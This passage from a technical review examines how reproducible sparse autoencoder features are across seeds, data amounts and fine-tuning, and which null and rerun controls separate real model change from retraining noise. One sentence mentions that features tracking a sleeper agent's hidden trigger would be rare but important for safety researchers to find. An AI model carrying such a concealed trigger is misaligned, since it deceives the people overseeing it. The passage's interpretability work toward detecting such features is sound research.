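Training more SAEs finds partners for only some of the unmatched features. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in any one SAE had no partner in the other eight. Many of these features were rare, but some were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another SAE. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model used that description to predict where it fired with 86.5 percent accuracy.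 Its closest match in the SAE it was compared with had an alignment of only 0.10 and fired on small groups of letters inside longer words.

The overlap also depends on the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell when they added features to the dictionary or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima, and suggest that TopK increases it because TopK is discontinuous.

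When a feature just makes the TopK cut-off, its activation jumps from zero to roughly the cut-off value. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that in public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, switching off one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89 percent of cases. During training, a tiny difference in activations could therefore change which features get updated, and the effects could build up.

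A tiny change in the stored activations used for training can change many of an SAE's features. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) tested how far researchers can compress these activations before the resulting SAEs change. Yeung counted a feature as surviving if its firing pattern correlated above 0.9 with that of some feature in the new SAE. For a TopK SAE on GPT-2, retraining with the same seed and data reproduced every feature. When Yeung changed one in a million of the stored numbers by the smallest step the number format allows, only 70.5 percent of the features survived, compared with 23 percent when the seed was changed.

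Using the same seed at two checkpoints is therefore not enough to make their SAEs comparable, because the activations will differ by far more than one part in a million. Most of the features that failed Yeung's test after the tiny change had shifted rather than disappeared, since 89.8 percent passed at a threshold of 0.7. The threshold matters even more with a new seed, where 59 percent of features survive at 0.7 and 84 percent at 0.5. Stecher and colleagues use 0.5 in their study of long-lived features, which gives some protection against retraining noise but accepts matches that may differ a good deal.

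### Data, training and quality

An SAE's features also depend on how many activations it was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million from the same model. The table shows the percentage of features that matched under Paulo and Belrose's rule, for ReLU SAEs and for BatchTopK SAEs, a version of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens.

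| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, the share of matched features rises from 2 to 29 percent, while reconstruction hardly changes. Ghosh and colleagues measure reconstruction by how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. A score of 1 means nothing is lost, and 0 means the model does no better than with the activation set to zero. On average, the SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored only 0.007 below the reference. An analyst who checked only reconstruction would consider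 the two SAEs equally good and might take the differences between their features for turnover.

Early in training, at 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed for 67 percent of the BatchTopK features, so most had a recognizable partner in this weak sense. But agreement means little if the paired features have low similarity. In one pair of ReLU features with middling similarity, one fired on medical words and the other on mathematical expressions and code.

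Even 29 percent may overestimate how much separate training runs agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the two features have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights. The study also has no second reference SAE with a different seed, so we don't know how much two SAEs trained on 500 million activations would share.

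It is also unclear whether the small SAEs had too little data or too little training. The paper describes a fixed number of training steps but also says that each activation is used only once. Both can't be true at the same batch size for an SAE with a hundredth of the data. Yeung's results suggest that the amount of training matters more than the amount of data, at least on a small scale. Training ten times as long on the same stored text raised the share of features that reappear with a new seed from 23 to 42 percent. When training was three times as long, the share was 33.3 percent with repeated text and 33.4 percent with fresh text.

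Li also found that overlap between seeds rises with the training budget. After about 200 million activations, SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with different seeds shared only 20 percent of their features, where a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Two SAEs that started from the same weights but saw the data in a different order shared 30 percent. The match rate therefore depends on the SAE's training budget as well as the model, so two teams with different budgets could report different turnover for the same pair of checkpoints.

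It is hard to verify that two dictionaries are of comparable quality except through reconstruction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. One part of the audit compared four variants of the same SAE design, each trained with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Scores on two families of tests, which remove features and check the effect on a classifier, could even fall as the SAE trained for longer. The audit also weakens a secondary finding of Ghosh and colleagues, that more data often fails to improve the other SAEBench scores, because those scores may be too noisy to show an improvement.

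### When must two SAEs agree?

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when reducing the data leaves the features intact. One SAE trains on N activations and the other on a random fraction q of them. The distance between their decoders is

$$d_D(\theta, \theta') = \min_{P} \big\lVert \bar D(\theta) - \bar D(\theta')P \big\rVert_F ,$$

where θ and θ′ are the weights of the two SAEs, the columns of D̄ are their decoder directions scaled to length 1, and P runs over all ways of reordering the features. The distance is zero if both dictionaries contain the same directions in any order. A matching formula applies to the encoders. The theorem says that both distances tend to zero as N grows, for any fixed q, under four conditions:

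- Both SAEs have the same design and training objective, and their data come from the same distribution.
- With enough data, the average loss on the sample approaches the true expected loss, uniformly over all possible SAEs.
- Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss on the sample.
- All SAEs with the lowest expected loss have the same features up to reordering, and any SAE with clearly different features has a clearly higher loss. This is called identifiability.

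The proof shows what each condition contributes. Let R be the expected loss and R\* its minimum. Let a be the largest gap between the sample loss and R over all possible SAEs, and let η be how far above the lowest sample loss training stops. For the trained SAE,

$$R(\hat\theta) \le R^* + 2a + \eta .$$

Going from the expected loss to the sample loss adds at most a, imperfect training adds at most η, and going back adds at most another a, so the trained SAE's expected loss is at most R\* + 2a + η. By identifiability, an SAE whose features are at least a distance ε from the best ones has an expected loss of at least R\* + Δ(ε), for some positive Δ(ε). So once 2a + η is smaller than Δ(ε), the trained SAE's features must be within ε of the best ones. The same holds for the other SAE, so the two SAEs' features are close to each other.

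More data reduces a, and better training reduces η. Neither affects Δ(ε), which depends on the activations and the SAE's design. If some other dictionary achieves the same loss, Δ(ε) is zero and no amount of data can guarantee that the SAEs agree.

Identifiability is the condition least likely to hold. Researchers choose the number of features and how many are active at once, and there is no particular reason to expect every choice to have a unique best dictionary. A single dead feature at the optimum violates the condition, because its direction has no effect on the loss. The third condition is doubtful too, because the loss has many local optima.

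These two failures are hard to tell apart by experiment. In Yeung's tests, SAEs trained on a lightly and a more heavily compressed copy of the activations kept 61 and 38 percent of the original features, respectively, but left 13.55 and 13.61 percent of the variance unexplained. All of these SAEs may be close to the optimum, which would mean that very different features can give almost the same loss. Or training may have stopped each of them at about the same distance above the optimum. Either way, an analyst can hardly use the loss to decide which dictionary is right.

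### The same reconstruction with different features

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a simple case in which identifiability fails completely. In place of an SAE, they analyse a linear autoencoder, which has no limit on how many features are active. Its m decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If these directions are the columns of a matrix W, the feature strengths for an activation h and the reconstruction are

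$$z = W^\top h, \qquad \hat h = Wz = WW^\top h .$$

Now let Q be any m × m orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that QQᵀ is the identity. Replace W by W′ = WQ. Then

$$z' = W'^\top h = Q^\top z, \qquad \hat h' = W'z' = WQQ^\top W^\top h = WW^\top h = \hat h .$$

The reconstruction is identical for every activation, but the features are different unless Q merely reorders them or flips their signs. Take four features and

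$$Q = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&-1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose an activation contains only the first concept, at strength 4, so that z = (4, 0, 0, 0). The new dictionary represents exactly the same activation with strengths (2, 2, 2, 2). Each new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with each old one, so at a threshold of 0.7 there are no matches and the measured turnover is 100 percent.

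The information about the first concept is still there. A linear classifier that reads all four strengths works equally well with either dictionary, because its weights can absorb Q. A classifier that reads only one strength worked perfectly before, but now it must use a feature that also responds to the other three concepts. Gupte and colleagues use this to explain why retraining an SAE on a changed model can restore its reconstruction without making its individual features as useful as before, though they do not claim that this must happen.

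The proof doesn't carry over directly to SAEs, because they are trained to represent activations with few active features. In the example, the old dictionary needs one feature and the new one needs four. The penalty in a ReLU SAE is the sum of the strengths, so it doubles from 4 to 8. A TopK SAE that allows only one active feature would keep one of the four strengths of 2 and lose three-quarters of the activation's squared length. The second concept is even harder to represent, because its new strengths are (2, −2, 2, −2) and an ordinary SAE cannot use negative strengths. Training therefore favours the old dictionary if the concepts usually occur one at a time, but much less so if they usually occur together in varying proportions.

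Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a sparse coding theorem that makes the role of sparsity precise. A dictionary satisfies the "spark condition" if two different sets of feature strengths, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same activation. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active features, and the data cover enough combinations of features, then the dictionaries must be the same up to the order and scale of their features.

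Real SAEs are far from meeting these requirements. They leave part of the variance unexplained, often more than 10 percent. They also have too many features for the theorem's guarantee to be practical. For n features with k active, the number of examples it requires is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from n. With 16 features and 3 active, that is 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues came close to recovering a dictionary of this size from 50,000, so training can need far fewer examples than the guarantee requires. But with 16,384 features and 64 active, the guarantee requires about 10³⁶³ examples. The theorem gives a reason to expect sparsity to help, but it can't certify any dictionary from a real language model.

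The spark condition also fails if too many features share too few dimensions. For example, if three feature directions lie in one plane, each is a combination of the other two, so an SAE that allows two active features can represent some activations in more than one way.

### Do the unstable features matter?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement between seeds is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They then checked how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs, counting a match when another SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A feature counts as stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of features were stable and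 about 10 percent were unstable.

The 10 percent figure understates how much turnover retraining alone can produce, because the remaining 38 percent of features appear in some SAEs but not others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, so retraining alone would produce a turnover of about 25 percent under this rule. Paulo and Belrose's results imply a far higher turnover of 58 to 70 percent, but they studied other layers and models and also required the encoders to match.

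The unstable features contribute little to the SAE's output. They fire on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate. Removing the unstable features made reconstruction and the model's prediction loss only slightly worse, while removing the stable ones made both much worse. Automatically generated descriptions of the unstable features also tended to be more superficial, with 39 percent mentioning a substring, compared with 11 percent for the stable features.

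Individual unstable features rarely reappear, but the space they occupy does. The team found that the dimensions that best capture the unstable directions in one SAE capture those in another almost as well. To show how this could arise, they built artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained on these data found the other 80 features with nearly every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 features violate the spark condition, so one would expect different SAEs to describe the plane differently.

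This is good evidence that an unmatched feature often reflects a different description of the same content. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The unstable features also occupy a fairly large space, about 60 percent of the available dimensions by their measure, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones.

Yeung's results are less reassuring. When Yeung matched features by how removing them changed GPT-2's predictions, 23 percent again had a match in an SAE trained with a new seed. Combinations of four features from the new SAE could rebuild only 12 to 15 percent of the unmatched ones. This is compatible with a shared space of hundreds of dimensions, but it rules out the simpler explanation that most unmatched features had just split or merged. However, these SAEs were trained only briefly, and longer training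 might have made them more similar.

A small average effect can also be misleading, because a feature that fires on one token in 500 hardly affects the average loss even if it determines what the model writes at that token. Features that track a sleeper agent's trigger would be rare in ordinary text, but a safety researcher would want to find them.

Longer training does not remove the instability. In this setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The noise also varies between models. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although a language model could still describe many of the features convincingly. A checkpoint from the start of training resembles this random model, so retraining noise may be greatest early in pretraining, when high turnover could be mistaken for rapid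 learning.

### Consistency as a standard measurement

Song and colleagues want researchers to treat consistency between training runs as a basic requirement for SAEs and to measure it routinely. Their main argument is practical. If every new SAE has different features, researchers have to interpret them all again, and methods that steer a model by changing a feature rest on something that may not reappear. They propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with n decoder directions each, it is

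$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac1n \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|a_i \cdot a'_{\pi(i)}|}{\lVert a_i \rVert \, \lVert a'_{\pi(i)} \rVert},$$

where π runs over all one-to-one pairings. The score is 1 if the dictionaries have the same directions up to order, sign and scale. On artificial data, where the true features are known, it closely tracked how well the SAEs had recovered them. TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations reached 0.80, and higher scores went with more similar descriptions of the matched features.

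Song and colleagues present TopK as a way to achieve consistency. In their artificial data, TopK SAEs recovered the true features with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. In language models, however, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 10 percent of features were unstable with TopK and only 0.3 percent with ReLU, at a similar number of active features. The ReLU SAE was more stable but left more of the variance unexplained, 17 percent compared with 11 percent for TopK. Song and colleagues also cite the 30 percent overlap in Llama as a result for standard SAEs, but those SAEs used TopK. One likely reason for the conflict is that the SAEs in the artificial test had exactly the right number of features and the right k, which nobody knows for a real model.

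PW-MCC can hide turnover because it is an average. Ten pairs with a similarity of 0.8 each give a score of 0.8, and so do six pairs at 1.0 and four at 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, turnover is zero in the first case and 40 percent in the second. Paulo and Belrose found that matched features tend to fall into a very similar group and a dissimilar one, so few pairs may have a similarity near the average. PW-MCC also ignores the encoder and can miss a change in firing patterns. It is more informative when researchers also report the full distribution of similarities and the score for two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds. If those two SAEs score only 0.80, a score of 0.75 between checkpoints is little evidence that the features changed during training.

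## How can change in the model be told from retraining and rerun noise?

Besides retraining noise, chance in the fine-tuning can make the SAEs for two checkpoints differ, because a run with a different seed would have produced a slightly different model. Researchers can measure retraining noise by retraining only the SAE on an unchanged model, and rerun noise by repeating only the fine-tuning.

### The null step

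At each step of a warm-started chain of SAEs, like the one Xu and colleagues built, the model changes and the SAE also gets more training. A null step gives the SAE the same extra training without changing the model. The researcher retrains the base model's SAE with the chain's recipe, but on activations from the base model itself, so any drift comes from retraining.

The null step comes from an anonymous paper under double-blind review. The team has released its SAEs and result tables as *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*. The release covers a small model, with 896 numbers per activation, and five fine-tuning chains on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. One chain uses supervised fine-tuning and the other four use PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. One of the PPO chains has shuffled rewards. The chains have 28 checkpoints in total. For each checkpoint, the team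 trained one SAE at each of four layers, giving 112 SAEs.

For comparison, the team ran 48 single null steps, 12 per layer, and 12 null chains of seven steps each. Seven rounds of retraining may move a feature further than one round does, so a long fine-tuning chain needs to be compared with a null chain rather than a single null step.

The main result is the share of the measured drift that retraining reproduces, calculated by dividing the drift in the null chain by the drift in the fine-tuning chain. At layer 18, this share is 95.1 percent for JumpReLU SAEs, which set a feature to zero when its strength is below a learned threshold. Without a null chain, an analyst would have attributed all of that drift to fine-tuning.

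The 95.1 percent share includes dead features, whose directions stay frozen during retraining. These lower the average drift in both chains and distort the share if one chain has more of them. Correcting for them reduces the share to 91.3 percent, which implies that more features were frozen in the fine-tuning chain. By these figures, fine-tuning adds about 5 to 9 percent of the drift.

The result is striking, but it covers only one layer of one small model and has not yet been peer reviewed. The team doesn't interpret its results for layer 23 because none of its SAEs reconstructed that layer acceptably. A high share means that average drift in decoder directions is a poor way to detect changes from fine-tuning, even if those changes are large.

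Features drift so much on an unchanged model partly because an SAE's directions settle much later than its loss. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but agreement between SAEs with different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. In an extreme case described in *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, reconstruction looked finished while the similarity between two SAEs' directions was within 1.5 percent of that expected from random dictionaries. If a chain starts from an SAE in this state, more training will move its features even if the model doesn't change. The 95 percent may therefore depend a good deal on how long the team trained its first SAE.

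### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an SAE has 1,000 live features before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning and retraining, 400 of them have no match, so raw turnover is 0.40. A null step with the same recipe leaves 340 without a match, for a turnover of 0.34.

It is tempting to subtract and say that the change in the model accounts for 0.06, or 60 features. But a feature can only be lost once. If retraining would have removed it anyway, it doesn't show up in the difference, even if the model really did drop it. Let r be the share of features that retraining removes, m the share that the change in the model would remove, and T the total turnover. If the two act independently, then

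$$T = 1 - (1 - r)(1 - m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{T - r}{1 - r} = \frac{0.06}{0.66} \approx 0.09 .$$

Independence is itself a guess. Rare features are probably more fragile in both respects, which would make the overlap larger.

| Overlap between the two kinds of loss | Implied m |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| As much as chance would give | 0.09 |
| Complete: the model also dropped all 340 features that retraining removes | 0.40 |

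So 0.06 is the lowest of these values, and the true value could be several times higher. It could also be zero, because the table assumes that retraining is equally noisy in both cases. An SAE that has to adapt to new activations may change more than one that continues on familiar ones. If this raises the noise from 0.34 to 0.40, the estimate of 0.06 falls to zero.

The null step also needs repeating. Suppose five null steps give 0.31, 0.33, 0.34, 0.35 and 0.37. The fine-tuned result of 0.40 is higher than all five, but it would be the highest one time in six even if fine-tuning had no effect and all six numbers came from the same distribution.

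A better correction is to find the features that survive when only the SAE changes, then count how many of those disappear after fine-tuning. Yeung's tests of storage formats, described in the previous section, show the benefit. When Yeung retrained an SAE on activations in a careful 8-bit format, nearly half of the features had no match, which made the format look destructive. But among features that also survived a change of seed, only 0.13 percent were lost in all three repeats, compared with 24.2 percent for a crude 4-bit format.

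Another check is whether features move in the same direction in every repeat of the chain. If fine-tuning moves a feature, it should move it the same way each time, whereas retraining noise should move it in a different direction each time. Suppose a feature's movement consists of a common part of length c and a random part of length n, at right angles to the common part and to the random parts in other chains. The movements in two chains then have a cosine similarity of c²/(c² + n²). If the common part is a third as long as the random part, this is 0.1, which is small but detectable over thousands of features. The null-step release includes four fine-tuning chains and four null chains at layer 18 for this test. The null chains are needed here too, because retraining can also move features in a consistent direction if the SAE is still improving.

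### Nulls that are too clean

For SAEs trained from scratch at each checkpoint, the obvious null is to train a second SAE on the same checkpoint. If both use the same seed and stored activations, however, the second SAE is an exact copy of the first, so the null turnover is zero. Any real comparison would exceed that, even if the model had changed by a meaningless amount. In Yeung's tests, changing 77 of the 15 billion stored numbers by the smallest possible step produced the full loss of about 30 percent described earlier.

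Changing the seed is the opposite extreme, and too harsh a standard for a study that uses one seed throughout. Yeung runs both, using the exact repeat as a ceiling for how many features can survive and the new seed as a floor. On GPT-2, the floor was 23 percent, but only 15.6 percent of the features survived the crude 4-bit format, so the format did more damage than a new seed. The floor has to come from the same model, layer and training budget, because it rises with longer training. Survival under the crude format stayed flat as the floor rose, which made the damage easier to see.

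Crosscoders have the same problem. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* compares a base model with a version tuned by reinforcement learning, and also compares the base model with itself as a control. When both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations, none of 12 crosscoders learned a feature specific to one side. This control removes too much variation to show how much noise to expect. When the two sides received activations from different halves of the data, the crosscoders learned 50 to 200 times as many such features as in the real comparison, so a difference in text alone can look like a very large difference between models.

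### The rerun band

Every chain in the null-step study comes from the same sequence of fine-tuned checkpoints. The null step can therefore show that the SAE's drift exceeds retraining noise, but only repeating the fine-tuning can show whether a second run would change the same features.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* with Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it to write calls to software functions. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. Most runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices.

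Their measure is related to feature turnover. They apply frozen SAEs, trained on the base model, at layers 14 and 22. For each of 500 text samples, they multiply the strength of each active feature at layer 14 by that of each active feature at layer 22, and they average the largest products over the samples. The 10,000 pairs with the highest averages are the "edges" of the model's co-activation graph. The distance between two models is the Jaccard distance between their sets of edges. Because the SAEs are frozen, the set of edges can change but the dictionary of features can't.

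Two SFT runs that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, while the SFT models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model. About 180 of 10,000 edges differed between two reruns, and about 300 differed between a fine-tuned model and the base. The distance between two runs of the same recipe was therefore more than half the distance that a single comparison would have attributed to fine-tuning.

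The rerun band is the range of distances between reruns. A fine-tuned model is outside the band if it is further from the base model than any two reruns are from each other.

| Training | Reruns | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT | 4 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5* |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, later follow-up | 20 | 0.0298–0.0390 | 0.0571–0.0635 | 20 of 20 |
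| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT of all weights | 4 | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 4 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |

*Includes the original run as well as the four reruns.

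SFT clearly changes the graph by more than chance, on two models. DPO sits at the edge of its band, and the number of runs outside it goes down and up again as training gets longer, so Chen and colleagues draw no conclusion from those counts. (The study's reinforcement learning runs belong to a later section.)

Training may have changed the model even when the distance falls inside the band. Suppose every run swaps the same c edges, plus n others that change in no other run. Each run then differs from the base in c + n edges, and two runs differ from each other in 2n. A run is outside the band only if c is greater than n, so the shared change must be larger than the noise to be detected. For DPO at 29 steps, both distances are about 165 edges, which would make roughly half of the changed edges common to all runs. This calculation is too simple for real graphs, because edges near the 10,000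 cut-off may change in any run for trivial reasons, and it counts those as shared. But it shows why Chen and colleagues treat a result inside the band as a non-detection.

### Why four reruns cannot give a p-value below 0.2

The base-to-SFT distance in the original run is 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. The distances between runs aren't independent, because four runs give six pairs and each run is in three of them. The extremely small probability that 17.8 standard deviations would imply for independent, normally distributed distances therefore doesn't apply. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation* also treats comparisons between seeds as dependent.

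Chen and colleagues ask what a band can guarantee without assumptions about the shape of the noise. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, which here means that the base model is just like one more rerun. In that case the k + 1 models are interchangeable, and any of them could be the odd one out, meaning that it is further from every other model than any two of the others are from each other.

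Two models can't both be the odd one out. Suppose A and C both were, and let G be any third model. Because A is the odd one out, A is further from G than C is. Because C is the odd one out, C is further from G than A is. Both can't be true. So at most one of the k + 1 models can have this property, and if they are interchangeable, each has the same chance of having it. The chance that it is the base model is therefore

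$$p \le \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With four reruns, this is 1/5, or 0.2, whether the base is slightly outside the band or a hundred times further away. To reach 0.05, a study needs 19 reruns, and the base must be further from every rerun than any two reruns are from each other. The 20-run SFT follow-up meets this standard, with p at most 1/21, or 0.048. For a single fine-tuned model outside the band, the limit is weaker, at 1/k. Public releases often have only one or two runs of a recipe, and two runs can't give a p below 1/3.

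The SFT result is stronger evidence than this limit suggests. Given the size of the gap between 0.038 and 0.057 and its replication on a second model, few people would seriously put the chance that it was luck at one in five. But getting a smaller p-value from four runs requires defending an assumption about the noise.

The base model also differs from a rerun because every run starts from it. In the simple model with c and n, runs with no shared change would be twice as far from each other as from the base, so a false alarm is less likely than the formula suggests. Chen and colleagues don't claim that this holds for their graphs.

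A comparison between two recipes needs fewer runs. At 29 steps, the four SFT models were 0.0571 to 0.0615 from the base and the four DPO models were 0.0317 to 0.0356 from it, so the ranges don't overlap. Eight runs can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and only two of those put the four largest distances in one group. If the recipes made no difference, the chance of a separation this complete would be at most 2/70, or about 0.03. The comparison shows that the recipes differ, but it can't isolate the cause, because the DPO runs also had less data and a tenth of the learning rate.

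### The base model and a random dictionary

Some studies compute a statistic only on the fine-tuned model. Even a result far above chance cannot show that training changed the statistic unless the base model is measured too. In Chen and colleagues' graph for the model they trained with reinforcement learning, the top 1 percent of active features at layer 22 receive 42.9 percent of the total edge weight. Shuffling the weights among the edges of the base graph gives about 33 percent, but the base model's figure without shuffling is already 42.7 percent, so training hardly changed the concentration.

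A model trained for equally long on different data can be a better comparison than the untrained base. Gupte and colleagues study models trained for several generations on text that earlier generations wrote. They compare each with a model that continued training for the same amount on real text, which separates the effect of synthetic text from the effect of longer training. But they have only one run of each kind, and their error bars cover only variation from retraining the SAE, so they have no rerun band.

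A random dictionary can test whether detecting a change depends on the learned features. Chen and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with 32,768 random directions and kept about the same number active. The SFT model stood out just as clearly, at 16.4 standard deviations compared with 15.9 for the trained SAE, both relative to a band from the reinforcement learning runs. Two measures computed directly from the activations, without a dictionary, also put all 20 SFT runs of the follow-up outside their band. The detection is therefore evidence that the activations changed, but not that the SAE's features are the right way to describe the change. Only claims about *which* features changed depend on the trained dictionary, and this control doesn't test those claims. Chen and colleagues tried only one random dictionary, so others might give somewhat different results.

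For studies that match directions, a random dictionary also gives the similarity expected by chance. Among n random directions in d dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine similarity of roughly √(2 ln n / d). For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions this is about 0.16, so a match above 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. In 128 dimensions, the same number of features gives about 0.39, so an average similarity of 0.5 would be much weaker evidence of a real match.

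### The same text, template and hardware

A fine-tuned model writes differently from its base, so if each model processes its own output, their features will differ because the text does. Giving both models the same text avoids this problem. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses a frozen SAE to guide reinforcement learning, includes such a test on Qwen3-1.7B. With identical maths and code solutions as input, 94.3 to 97.1 percent of the 1,000 features most often active before training were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. Without reruns, we can't tell whether the 3 to 6 percent that dropped out exceeds the normal difference between two runs.

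The text around a request also affects the features measured. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) varied each of 1,000 prompts while leaving the model unchanged. Some variants added irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper, and others changed only punctuation or wording. Mei and Ma measured the features at the same part of the request each time. In all 27 SAEs, from eight language models, added context and wrappers changed the features more than edits to punctuation or wording did.

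These changes don't average out over many prompts. Mei and Ma selected features that responded consistently to one set of variants and tested them on another. These features moved in the expected direction 95 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for randomly chosen ones. A wrapper's effect is therefore systematic and looks much like an effect of training.

The chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, can distort a comparison between a base model and its chat version. If an analyst uses a template for the chat model and plain text for the base, the comparison includes the effect of the template. Using plain text for both removes this effect, but the chat model then processes text in a format it rarely saw in fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found a larger change in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B than in their own Qwen models, and they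 warn that the missing template may explain part of it. It seems best to run both models with and without the template and trust only the changes that appear in both cases.

Hardware can also affect the measurement. After submitting their paper, Chen and colleagues found that rebuilding the base model's graph on a different type of GPU, with the same weights, text and software, moved it by 0.0367, as far as one SFT rerun is from another. They suspect that small differences in 16-bit arithmetic reorder the edges near the cut-off. In their original results, the number of DPO runs outside the band rose from none to two to four as training got longer, and they had claimed that the effect grew with training. With all graphs built on one type of GPU, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim. The SFT result still held because its margin was much larger than the hardware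 effect.

### The order in which to run the controls

Most of these controls take little work compared with the last one, so it makes sense to start with those that can refute a claim in an afternoon.

1. Fix the text, the template and the type of GPU, and process the base model twice. A frozen dictionary should show zero turnover between the two passes. If it doesn't, the analyst has to find the cause before comparing any models.
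2. Compute every statistic on the base model as well, and on a model with the same amount of ordinary continued training if the claim is about a particular kind of data.
3. Repeat the measurement with a random dictionary. If the result is the same, the claim should be about activations in general, unless other evidence singles out particular features.
4. If the study retrains its SAEs, run the null step with the same number of steps and tokens as the real chain, and repeat it several times. Use the features that survive every null run as the starting list for measuring turnover. A frozen dictionary needs no null step.
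5. Rerun the fine-tuning with new seeds. Four reruns are enough to show roughly how wide the band is, and 19 are needed for a p-value of 0.05. If the budget doesn't stretch to any, the finding applies to one trained model and may not hold for the training method.

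## What does feature turnover show about pretraining?

Many features appear in a burst near the start of pretraining, and most change slowly after that. Three studies support this, all using Pythia models, which train for 143,000 steps. They differ on when a feature has settled, because its firing pattern and its decoder direction settle at different times.

| | Xu and colleagues | Ge and colleagues | Stecher and colleagues |
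|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia-160M, 410M and 1.4B; two Stanford GPT-2 models | Pythia-160M and 6.9B | Pythia-160M and 410M |
| Checkpoints | Nearly 60 for Pythia-410M | 32 | 7 |
| Procedure | Warm-started chain | One crosscoder | Independent SAEs, matched by firing pattern |
| Training data | 300 million tokens for the first SAE, 5 to 15 million for each later one | 800 million tokens | 256,000 activations for each SAE |

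The three studies use models from the same family, so their agreement about timing is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. None of them reports a null step.

### When do features appear?

Ge and colleagues find two main groups of features. Initialization features are present in the untrained model. They weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then gradually fade. Emergent features mostly start to form around step 1,000 and reach full strength at different times after that, some abruptly and others gradually. They tend to last once formed, and most are alive at more than 60 percent of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints are at or after step 1,000, so a feature that first appears at step 1,000 must survive almost to the end of training to pass 60 percent.

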